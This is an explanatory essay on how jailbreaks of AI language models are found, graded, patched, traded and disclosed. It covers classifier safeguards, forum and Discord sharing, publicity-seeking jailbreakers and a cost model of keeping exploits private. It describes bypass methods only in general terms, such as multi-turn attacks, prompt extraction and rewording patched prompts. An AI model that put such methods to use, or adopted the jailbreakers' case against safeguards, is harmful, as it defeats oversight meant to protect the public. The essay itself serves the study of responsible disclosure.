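# Why AI jailbreakers publish some exploits and keep others private

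## What is a jailbreak, who looks for them, and what can a finder do with one?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The companies that train these models, known as developers, teach them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. People outside those companies look for wordings that get the answer anyway, some for fun and some for a living. An exploit is a specific jailbreak that works on at least one current model, and its finder is the person or group that discovers it.

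Someone who finds a jailbreak often knows something about a model that its developer does not. What they do with that knowledge largely determines whether the developer learns of it, and in how much detail.

### The safeguards around a hosted model

Most of the best-known models are hosted, meaning they run on their provider's servers and users reach them over the internet. The provider can therefore put defences around the model as well as inside it, and can later review what people did with it. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives up both advantages.

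A model learns from an enormous body of text, some of it dangerous, and the developer then trains it further to decline harmful requests. Jailbreaks work because this second round of training does not delete the dangerous knowledge. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* quotes an expert as saying that the developer changes how the model expresses things, but the information about building bombs remains in the model.

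The next layer is safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, explains how they work on Fable 5, a model the company was bringing back after US export controls had forced it offline. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software and is available only to a few trusted partners. The classifiers are a large part of what makes Fable 5 safe enough for everyone else to use.

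In a companion post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Ransomware is prohibited use. Penetration testing and writing attack code are high-risk dual use, because professionals do both every day and criminals do them too. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. The classifiers aim to block the first two categories. They also block a large fraction of the third, because Anthropic set them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic calls these extra refusals the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that the false alarms would annoy people.

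Finally, providers search past conversations for patterns of misuse, which requires keeping those conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company says this change has hurt it somewhat with customers but lets it research and respond to jailbreaks.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Because there are several layers of safeguards, "it has been jailbroken" can mean quite different things. A user may persuade the model not to refuse and still be blocked by a classifier. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far into forbidden territory they reach.

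A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request lies in the safety margin or, at worst, in the ambiguous zone beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity because the attacker gains little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one prompt. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and it thought that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

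Government testers, such as the team Xander Davies leads at the UK AI Security Institute, look for the more serious jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described his team's target as a method that a user can apply repeatedly, over many exchanges, to get accurate and harmful information, so a single rude answer does not count. By December 2025 the team had broken every frontier model it tested, though the effort varied widely. According to the summary of his talk, Davies reported that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

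People openly disagree about how to grade a given jailbreak. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks almost at once. Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. Its main evidence is that many weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify. The two views are compatible, since Schneier is asking whether the restriction held and Anthropic is asking what people got from the model when it didn't. But Anthropic is grading its own product, and it says the industry has no agreed scale.

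It is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. On the last criterion, called discoverability, a method that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The same exploit can therefore rate as more or less severe depending on what its finder has done with it.

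### Why a patch is less clean than a software fix

A patch is a change to the model or its classifiers that stops an exploit from working. The word comes from ordinary software, where a flaw usually sits in an identifiable piece of code. A programmer rewrites that code and checks that the old attack fails, and everyone who installs the update is rid of the flaw. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to discover and patch than jailbreaks.

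A developer can respond to a jailbreak by collecting examples of the exploit and using them to retrain the model or a classifier. There is no faulty line of code to rewrite, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and the flexibility that lets it follow unusual requests applies to honest and dishonest ones alike. After retraining, a rewording that looks different enough from the examples may still get through.

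Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks similar techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A software fix need not make the program worse for honest users, but this patch did, to block what Anthropic regards as routine defensive work. Patching a minor jailbreak can plausibly do more harm than the jailbreak itself. Some jailbreaks also can't be patched quickly, and the draft scale lets assessors raise the severity of one that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

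This is why it matters how much the developer learns about an exploit. A developer that has only a working prompt can block that prompt and close variants. If it also learns why the prompt works and what else the finder tried, it can search for other prompts that exploit the same weakness.

### Who looks for exploits, and where they meet

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who set out to make language models misbehave, dates from a time when formal teams for attacking the models barely existed. It is based on 28 in-depth interviews with people who had all sorts of jobs.

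Many finders are hobbyists who want fiction that the model refuses to write, or who enjoy the puzzle. A few prompt hackers, such as the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, have become well known for jailbreaking. Security professionals look for exploits as part of their work, at a government institute like Davies's, at another technology company or independently. Criminals want the model's output. ReliaQuest, a security company that watches underground forums, reports that criminals spend less money and time building their own models than manipulating mainstream ones. One person can belong to several of these groups and move between them.

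Looking for jailbreaks takes no special training. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) measured the complexity of over two million real conversations, some from jailbreaking communities and some from general chatbots, and did not find jailbreak attempts to be significantly more complex. They studied how people write when they try, whereas Davies's seven hours of expert work is a measure of how long it takes to succeed against a well-guarded model. Many people can try, but far fewer are likely to find something that gets past the strongest safeguards.

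Jailbreakers use different platforms for different purposes, according to Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote a 2026 report on the subject for Open Measures, a firm that tracks activity across online platforms. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, he said that people come across jailbreaking tactics and tools on 4chan, an anonymous message board. They develop them together on Discord, which hosts group chats that can be closed to outsiders, and sell on Telegram, a messaging app with large channels. X serves as advertising, with many posts linking to the places where this work happens, though Aliapoulios called his description of X's role "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

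Other sources support parts of this map. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* supports the description of Telegram as a marketplace. It counted 13.6 million posts there advertising AI services in a single October, compared with 27,448 on Signal, the next platform, and fewer still on Discord and 4chan. Jailbreaks are only some of the services advertised, however. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes 4chan as a hub for advice on using generative AI to make non-consensual imagery. It has also recorded "sovereign citizens", who believe that ordinary law does not bind them, swapping prompts on both X and Telegram to get the answers they want from chatbots. Telegram is therefore used for sharing as well as selling, and the roles are less distinct than the map suggests. The map also leaves out professionals who quietly report exploits to developers, because Open Measures and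 Flashpoint monitor threats and would not see those reports.

### One exploit and six things to do with it

Suppose a novelist who wants a realistic hacking scene finds that framing her request a certain way makes a hosted model write working software that steals passwords, and the classifiers miss it. The framing works about two times in three, and she has not got it to work for any other forbidden task, so in Anthropic's terms the jailbreak is narrow and harmful. She can publish the method, publish only the result, share the method in a closed group, report it to the developer, sell it, or use it and tell nobody.

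If she posts the method on X, the developer learns it at the same time as everyone else. Its staff can run the prompt, vary it, check it against their other models and train a classifier on the results. Strangers will do some of that work by posting improved versions. Until the developer patches the model, anyone who wants to steal passwords has the method too. Someone at the company also has to notice the post and believe it, and public claims have a poor record. Stevens recalls in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that much of what circulated in the early years was unverified and often did not work.

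She might instead make a partial disclosure by posting a screenshot of the program with the prompt cropped out. The developer then learns that its safeguards against malware probably have a gap, but not how the prompt got past them. If it has kept the conversation, its staff can search for the text in the screenshot and may find the prompt with it. Otherwise, the two sides can only argue about what the screenshot proves. Such a dispute arose in June 2026, when Pliny posted examples from Fable 5. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone defeating its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content.

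In a closed Discord group of forty people, members will probably improve the exploit. One might get it to work every time, and another might find that it also works on a second kind of task. The developer won't learn of this unless a member talks or one of its own staff has joined. It may see more malware requests that resemble each other from several accounts, without knowing that they have a common source. By the time the method leaks, it may work on more kinds of task than the version the novelist found.

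A report gives the developer the most help. Our novelist can send the prompt, its success rate and a list of what did not work, answer questions, and test the patch when it is ready. If she also agrees not to publish until the developer has had time to act, this is called coordinated disclosure. Davies says his team finds attacks, reports them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and works with them on the fix. In the Amazon case, Anthropic at first complained that the US government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Once it had the full report, it could rerun the one demonstration of attack code on at least eight other models, all of which reproduced it, and train the new classifier by the end of the month. Anthropic has since opened a programme for jailbreak reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Other companies may be harder to report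 to. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* complains that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak, and that most existing channels demand overly broad confidentiality agreements.

How much a developer learns from the sale of a jailbreak depends on the buyer. The developer may buy the jailbreak itself through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws that meet its rules. A criminal buyer has every reason to keep the method from the developer, and often from his own customers as well. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* covers a subscription chatbot for criminals that resells jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's model. The developer may still see an advertisement for a jailbreak. In June 2026 ZeroFox's *Flash Report* noted offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for two of Anthropic's models.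 Such an advertisement gives the name of a model and a claim that may be false.

Finally, she can write her scene and tell no one about the exploit. The prompt and the answer are on the provider's servers, so the developer could find the exploit there, but little distinguishes that conversation from millions of others. The classifiers let it through, and a novelist who asks only a few times leaves hardly any pattern, while a thief who used the same exploit every day would leave one. OpenAI (2025) writes that its safety teams use what they learn from shutting down malicious users to improve detection and the behaviour of its models. Reviewers who catch a user this way see what that person did with the exploit, but must work out for themselves how reliable it is and what else it can unlock. If the novelist had run an open-weight model on her own computer, the developer would have no conversation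 to find.

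## Why do some finders publish their exploits?

Publishing an exploit tends to make it stop working sooner, since it shows the developer what to patch. The developer may also warn or suspend the account that used it. Yet people have posted jailbreaks since ChatGPT came out, and they give four main reasons. They enjoy the puzzle, they want credit from other jailbreakers, they believe that information and models should be free, and they believe that exposure forces developers to improve.

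### Fun, credit and worry

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* is the fullest account of the early publishers. Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed 28 people for it in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them who else to interview. They kept the interviews loosely structured, and after the first one they began asking participants to attack a model while sharing their screen. They avoid exact counts on principle, but they use "most" to mean more than half of the participants and "many" to mean between 7 and 13.

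Most of the finders interviewed did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in the open. One wanted people to understand that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have the technology under control. When the researchers asked directly about outside rewards, many also mentioned social credit, meaning recognition for adding something to the discussion or attention on social media. The interviews may understate how much credit matters, since curiosity is a more flattering reason to volunteer than a wish for followers.

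Later research also supports enjoyment of the puzzle as a motive. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that 13 to 14 per cent of respondents gave each of three reasons for jailbreaking: entertainment, exploring what the chatbot could do, and getting specific information. Most jailbreakers gave only one of the three. These reasons explain why people look for exploits better than why they publish them, since people can enjoy a puzzle, explore a chatbot or get an answer without telling anyone.

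For some finders, the audience is part of the fun. One interviewee, who had performed improvised comedy, described the cycle of making something, publishing it and answering the replies as a kind of play. Another put the active scene at perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who kept messing around with each other's ideas in group chats.

People in this small scene were careful about crediting ideas. One participant worried that the interviewers had credited him with examples he had only collected, and pointed out that his post gave the source of each. If people keep track of credit, coming up with an idea earns respect, and a finder has to share the idea to be known for it.

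Inie and colleagues recruited people through their public activity and defined the practice they studied as one of open sharing. Their interviews are therefore good evidence about publishers but cannot show how publishers differ from finders who keep their exploits private. Participants also said they had no interest in doing harm, but the researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes on a video call.

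### Jailbreak Chat and a job at Anthropic

Credit can turn into paid work. One interviewee gave what he called a banal answer about his motives: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Alex Albert's career shows how that might happen.

Albert was a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington when he created Jailbreak Chat, a website for jailbreak prompts, early in 2023. He gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own, according to Metz (2023) in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*. He told Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise refuse was like unlocking the next level of a game. He also started a newsletter, which he said had several thousand followers by April.

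According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the site specialised in universal jailbreaks and gave prompts a public score. Anyone could submit a prompt, which went up after brief vetting, and logged-in users voted on whether it worked. The page listed the prompts with the most net votes first. Users could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working could lose its place.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers, who attack a system to find weaknesses so that its owners can fix them. But it was Anthropic that hired Albert, whose newsletter of 30 June 2023 was headed "Anthropic's first prompt engineer". By the time of The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, a podcast about the Claude 3 models, he was leading the company's work with outside developers. Behind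 the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026) introduces him as a research product manager working on the next model.

Jailbreak Chat probably helped Alex Albert get his job at Anthropic, though the public record doesn't prove it. He joined the company about half a year after starting the site. Inie and colleagues write that developers urgently needed red teamers and prompt engineers at the time and used the best-known jailbreakers' public accounts as a resource. A student who ran a popular collection of jailbreaks would have been easy to find. However, he was also studying for a relevant degree and had other experience. The speaker biography in AI Engineer's *Alex Albert* mentions Jailbreak Chat and the Anthropic job in the same sentence but doesn't say that one led to the other, and it also lists work as a software engineer at Google.

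Other jailbreakers could see that a student had published exploits against the leading models and that Anthropic had then hired him. Even if Anthropic would have hired him anyway, anyone hoping for a similar job had a reason to post under a recognisable name.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny uses a recognisable pseudonym. He told VentureBeat in May 2024 that he had started jailbreaking about nine months before and had never jailbroken anything else. His early posts attracted a few friends on Twitter, and they set each other challenges, such as getting customised versions of ChatGPT to leak their hidden instructions. The group grew into BASI, a Discord server for people who want to learn jailbreaking. VentureBeat dates the server to May 2023, which is before Pliny says he began, so one of the two dates must be wrong.

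According to John V, who appeared with his collaborator Pliny on the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), the server had about 40,000 members by the end of 2025. Pliny also keeps a public collection of prompts called Libertas. The two men lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who test AI systems, sometimes under contract. Pliny was already doing contract work in 2024, including some red teaming, though he did not name his clients. He said AI companies had contacted him and were "quite impressed". As far as he knew, no government or contractor had tried to buy jailbreaks from him. He accepts grants and donations but says he never set out to get rich.

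He told VentureBeat that he does this because he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, and that a new jailbreak feels like a victory over all the researchers and money on the other side. He enjoys beating an opponent as well as solving the puzzle.

On the podcast, he gave freedom of information and freedom of speech as his main reasons for liberating models, which he called central to his work. He argues that people and models will become so closely connected that limits on one will limit the other. If someone does much of their thinking with a chatbot, its refusals narrow what they can think about. He had earlier told VentureBeat that removing the "chains" would also reduce the chance of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI. He did not give this second argument the substantial support it needs, since it assumes both that models may become sentient and that they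 would resent us for their training.

His conduct suggests that he means what he says about openness. Partnerships on the BASI server must publish everything they produce. He lent his name to a track of HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking competition, on condition that the organisers release the data, and he gave up the chance to win a cash bounty from Anthropic because the company would not release its data. However, John V explained that some companies offer early access to their newest technology only to testers who agree to keep quiet, and that BT6 would rather sign than miss the chance. "We're open source up until we can't be," he said. Developers can therefore use early access to persuade people who love exploring models to keep their findings private.

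Pliny has also defended publication as a way of improving safety, which seems to conflict with his wish to see restrictions on models removed. He told VentureBeat that safeguards are "relatively fruitless endeavors", but said in the same interview that red teaming is the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them. He partly explained this later on the podcast, where he distinguished restrictions on what a model may say, which he would happily do without, from holes in the surrounding system, such as one that lets an AI assistant leak somebody's credit card number. BT6 looks for these holes and avoids work that changes a model's personality. However, many of the exploits that made Pliny famous attack the restrictions.

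He says less about wanting credit, but he signs his work. Some of his prompts contain a decorative line that spells out his name, and people who copy the prompt copy his signature too. He says this line has turned up in unrelated WhatsApp messages. On the podcast he suggested that the more developers train their models against his collection, the stronger his mark on those models becomes, so even a patch can give him recognition.

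### The race to be first

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10.30 on the morning of 13 May 2024, Pacific time. At 2.29 that afternoon, Pliny posted a prompt on X that got past its safeguards. VentureBeat reported the time to the minute, which suggests that people judge these posts partly by how soon they follow a model's release.

Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever announces it first. Someone who posts the same exploit a day later may have found it independently, but to everyone else it looks like a copy. A finder who wants credit therefore has to guess how soon someone else will find the same exploit.

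Different jailbreakers are likely to discover the same exploits because they learn from the same public examples and adapt each other's ideas. They can also start at the same time, since a new model becomes available to thousands of them at once. This kind of overlap also happens in academic research. Inie and colleagues note that two teams released tools for generating jailbreaks automatically at around the same time, and both called theirs AutoDAN.

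A finder who delays publishing can quickly lose the chance to be first. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance each day that someone else posts the exploit. The chance that nobody has done so after *n* days is 0.95 to the power of *n*, which is about 21 per cent after 30 days and 1 per cent after 90. If the daily chance is only 1 per cent, the finder still has about a 40 per cent chance of being first after 90 days. So a finder who wants credit can give the developer three months to respond if he expects little competition, but probably not if he has just broken a famous model on the day of its release.

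Besides rediscovery, a finder who waits risks the developer changing the model for unrelated reasons, which may break the exploit before anyone else has seen it. Some of the 2023 interviewees saw methods stop working from one week to the next. Public interest also fades, so a jailbreak that would be news when everyone is first trying a model is much less likely to be news two months later.

Finders have a reason to publish the whole prompt when their reputation depends on other people getting the same result. On Jailbreak Chat, for example, prompts rose through the votes of people who had tried them. A screenshot alone would show when a finder made the claim without revealing the method, but others couldn't use it to test the prompt.

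Arguments about who was first can last for years, and a dated public post gives a finder evidence that someone who kept the same idea private lacks. On Latent Space, Pliny's side complained that Anthropic had only just discovered jailbreaks spread over several messages, which hackers had been using for a long time. They also pointed to a post in which Pliny had described how attackers could use AI agents, about 11 months before Anthropic reported a real case.

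The evidence that fear of being beaten makes people publish sooner is circumstantial. Pliny also enjoys the contest and keeps old prompts that he can adapt to a new model, which could explain his speed. The fear also doesn't affect finders who don't care about credit. But finders who do care risk losing credit if they agree to delay publication.

### What gets attention

Publicity also influences which exploits people look for and post. A new flagship model draws more interest than an older or obscure one, and forbidden topics also attract attention. Participants in the 2023 interviews described games where the aim was to get a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, recommend cannibalism or turn the world into paper clips. Anyone can see from a screenshot of such an answer that the model has misbehaved, which is not true of most software flaws.

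A failure's potential harm has much less influence on how widely it spreads. GPT-4o's first public jailbreak let people generate explicit lyrics and have the model try to diagnose patients from X-rays. Several people Inie and colleagues interviewed doubted that the outputs with the most press coverage, such as offensive language, were the most harmful. They worried more about misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of hijacking any product that takes instructions in ordinary language. One said that rude text on the user's own screen hardly matters, but that an attack becomes a problem when it affects other people.

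Some jailbreakers think publicity has distorted the field. 0dev's *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarises a cybersecurity professional's complaint that Pliny's methods are basic and out of date. The critic also fears that sensational posts will frighten the public into supporting rules that hurt open models. A single Reddit post is weak evidence about the quality of Pliny's work, but it does raise the possibility that publishing exploits in the name of freedom may lead to more restrictions.

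Much useful work is hard to turn into a post that people want to share. One interviewee tested models for bias by making a grid of groups of people and attack methods, then working through the combinations. This produces a table of failure rates, which few people would share. Attacks that take a long conversation are harder to show in a picture, as are leaks that appear only when a company connects a model to its email or customer records. A tester who finds such a leak under contract may also not be allowed to talk about it.

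Posts also tend to leave out failed attempts. If a finder generates a hundred answers and shows only the shocking one, readers can't tell how often the exploit works. Most of the interviewees had no system for recording their prompts or results, although many thought they should have one. One described his records as a jumbled mess. So even a finder who wanted to tell the developer how often an exploit worked might not know.

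As a result, the number of public jailbreaks is a poor measure of how many work. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that tested attacks from online communities on several models, reports success rates of 2.8 per cent for those from Discord, 2.1 per cent for those from Reddit and 1.3 per cent for those from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of the failed attacks may have worked until developers patched the models. Even so, anyone who monitors these communities has to test many prompts to find the few that work.

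### Does publication make models safer?

People who publish exploits often say they are doing the public a favour. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Albert, from when he ran his site, is titled *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. Pliny has said that he and others like him are helping developers do their job.

Developers partly agree. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from how they use them, though it may ban users who keep breaking its rules. Brockman wrote that OpenAI releases its models partly so that the public can look for weaknesses. Inie and colleagues report that many of the techniques they saw soon stopped working on the most popular models, partly, they believe, because the people using these techniques were open about them. The researchers did not compare public exploits with privately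 reported ones, so their study doesn't show which route led to better repairs.

Publication also reaches people whom a private report would miss. A member of one company's professional red team admitted that the team had started with a framework from academic research and ended up doing what every Twitter user had been doing for six months. John V says that several security start-ups copy material from the BASI server to build their products. Programmers who use language models also need to know about weaknesses. One interviewee felt strongly about publicising an attack with no known fix, so that people could avoid building products it would break.

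The objection to publishing is that it gives a working method to people who could not have found it themselves. Anyone could paste Pliny's GPT-4o prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. Jailbreak Chat sorted its prompts so that visitors with no skill could start with the ones other users had found most reliable. One user of the site sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Only one of the 28 interviewees recalled being criticized for publishing, by someone who thought his post was making jailbreaking more popular.

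Pliny has an answer to this objection. He argued on Latent Space that the safeguards protect nobody, because an experienced attacker who meets resistance from one model will switch to another. That may be true of experienced attackers, but the objection is about beginners, who gain the most from a ready-made prompt and may not know which other model to try.

A published exploit helps beginners less if they could easily have found it themselves, so publishing it does not add much danger. In the early days, exploits were often easy to find. Most of the amateurs in the interviews spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Inie and colleagues summarise a later experiment with 92 people, in which users without technical training or expertise in language models could also jailbreak them, although participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

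Davies's team of experts now needs hours to get past the best-protected models' safeguards against biological misuse. Anyone who posts an equivalent exploit saves readers those hours and gives them an attack that most of them lack the skill to find. The objection to publishing therefore becomes stronger as safeguards improve, as does the case for telling the developer, whose own staff may have missed the exploit for the same reason amateurs did.

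The benefit of publishing also depends on how well the developer can fix the flaw. Pliny claims that none of his jailbreaks has been fully patched, and that when people tell him one has stopped working, he can usually revive it by trying a few more times or changing the wording. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody independently verified the claim in the interviews where he made it. But if he is right, it counts against the idea that publishing exploits forces developers to improve.

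Repairs also have drawbacks. Some of the 2023 interviewees complained that models were becoming bland, and one described the problem as "incurable LinkedIn brain condition". Pliny says that each new layer of protection makes models less capable and less creative, yet he publishes jailbreak prompts that developers use to build those layers. This is strange for someone who wants models to be free, unless he expects the developers' protections to fail in the end.

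Whether the developer sees the post in time also matters. According to *PrompTrend*, 42.9 per cent of the jailbreaks it tracked appeared first on Discord. A company that monitors only formal collections of jailbreaks sees an attack after other people have had a chance to improve it.

Coordinated disclosure delays publication but would keep many of its benefits, because other companies and the public would still learn about the exploit. Pliny has accepted a similar delay for data from jailbreaking competitions, saying companies could release it late as long as they did release it. Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder being able to reach the developer and on the developer acting, and AI Frontiers' complaint about missing channels suggests that finders can't always reach the developer. Where a channel does exist, the safety argument supports publishing eventually, but it gives little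 reason to post a working prompt four hours after a launch. A wish to be first, or to show everyone that the safeguards don't hold, better explains posting that quickly.

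## Why do finders keep an exploit to themselves or a small group?

People who want to keep using an exploit have reason not to post it, since the developer may patch it after seeing the method. The publishers described so far mostly wanted the fun or the credit of breaking a model, which they could have even if the exploit stopped working the next day. Someone who wants a steady supply of what the model refuses to write, such as erotic fiction or phishing emails, needs the exploit to keep working.

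### The prompts that stayed on Discord

Successful secrecy leaves researchers little to study. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found a partial case of secrecy while tracing how jailbreak prompts moved around the internet. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. As a check, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

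Jailbreakers copy and edit each other's work, so many of the 1,405 prompts were versions of the same text. The researchers compared every pair by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm found 131 groups of linked prompts. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The larger groups lasted 208 days and spread to seven of the sources.

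A group of prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites later, with an average lag of 23 days. The researchers called one group "Anarchy" because its prompts tended to draw out unethical answers. Its first prompt dates from 3 April 2023. The group took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, nearly five times the average, and 142 days to get to Reddit.

Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been intentional. In Discord comments, they found people explicitly asking others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Those people may have been hiding from OpenAI or from moderators. Platforms do act against jailbreakers. In December 2025, Reddit removed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with over 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

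These Discord servers were not very private. The researchers found them through a public directory, by checking the 20 largest that matched the word "ChatGPT". The data would not include an unlisted server shared by five friends, or a prompt that never left it. The Anarchy case therefore shows how long members can honor a request for discretion on a server that strangers can find and join, but not how common such requests are. Some jailbreaking servers don't make them, as the publication rule on Pliny's BASI server shows.

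It is also unclear how much the secrecy achieved. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT, asking each of 390 forbidden questions five times. The prompts succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the March 2023 version, 67 per cent on the June version and 10 per cent on the November version. Most of these groups had already spread widely in public by June. So for much of 2023 a jailbreaker could post a prompt on Reddit and keep using it for months, and a patch may not have been an immediate threat to the people keeping Anarchy private.

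When the patch came, it seems to have targeted prompts that OpenAI knew about. The November version refused the old jailbreaks even when the researchers attached a harmless question, such as what one plus one makes, which suggests that OpenAI had trained some part of its system to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. Of the 129 prompts the researchers tested from the smaller groups, three still worked more than 80 per cent of the time in November, and two of those came from Discord. Of the 16 prompts in that sample that worked best on the March version, eight came from Discord and two from Reddit, although the two platforms had supplied similar shares of the whole collection. This fits the idea that better exploits stay in semi-closed places, but the numbers are far too small to establish it.

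### What publishing costs the finder

Suppose an exploit is worth *u* a week to its finder, in money or any other unit, and would keep working for *L* weeks if kept private or *M* weeks if published. The finder gives up *u*(*L* − *M*) by publishing, and so publishes when the reward for doing so is greater than that. The reward may be reputation, a better chance of a job or the satisfaction of embarrassing a large company.

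For example, an exploit might be worth 10 a week to its finder, with a reward of 100 for publishing it and a developer that patches public exploits in two weeks. If the exploit would last 20 weeks in private, the finder loses 10 × (20 − 2) = 180 by publishing, and so keeps it private. If it would last only five weeks, the loss is 10 × (5 − 2) = 30, and the finder publishes it. The loss equals the reward if the exploit would last 12 weeks.

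So the exploits that would last longest in private are the least likely to be published. If five exploits would last 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 weeks in private, with everything else as before, their finders publish the two shortest-lived and keep the other three. Anyone who studied only the public posts would see exploits that last an average of 7.5 weeks in private, while the average for all five is 15. The two published exploits work for two weeks each after posting, and the other three work for a total of 60 weeks, so unpublished exploits account for over 90 per cent of the time during which somebody can misuse the model.

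This sorting depends on finders having some idea of how long an exploit will last. If their guesses were no better than chance, they would publish durable and fragile exploits equally often. But they can make a rough guess, because a trick that is already widely discussed on Discord will probably stop working soon, and one that has survived two updates may well survive a third.

The value *u* also varies widely between people. A puzzle-solver who has no use for the answers loses nothing by publishing even a durable exploit, so some long-lived exploits do reach the public. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 79 per cent did so only once, while 28 refined their prompts for more than 100 days. The most prolific account quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models. It shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, but on three Discord servers that people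 could join only by invitation.

Sharing an exploit within a small group can be a sensible compromise, because the finder gets some credit and help without telling the developer. But the risk of a leak grows quickly with the size of the group. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the method in any week, a group of five has about a 5 per cent chance of a leak that week and a group of forty has about a 33 per cent chance. Asking members not to spread the prompt is an easy way to lower those odds, but nobody can enforce the request against a member who would rather have the credit.

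### Slow patches and rival finders

In the example, the developer patches a public exploit within two weeks. If the patch takes 15 weeks instead, a finder loses 50 by publishing the 20-week exploit, and one who would have kept it now posts it. In 2023 many patches seem to have been at least that slow. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

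The faster a developer patches published jailbreaks, the sooner a finder loses the use of an exploit by publishing it, so fast patching gives people who rely on an exploit more reason to hide it. Patching quickly still makes sense, because strangers can use a public exploit until it is fixed. But if public jailbreaks become rarer after a company speeds up its patches, the company can't assume that its model has become harder to break, because finders may be keeping more exploits private.

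A patch may also fail to stop an exploit completely. Small changes in wording raised the success rate of the best old prompts on the November 2023 version from 48 to 86 per cent. A finder who expects to revive a patched exploit this easily loses little by posting it. That may partly explain why Pliny, who says he can usually do this, posts so freely.

Finders lose little by publishing an exploit for an open-weight model. The developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so a published exploit works on them for as long as a private one would. Keeping it private would only help preserve its use on the developer's next model.

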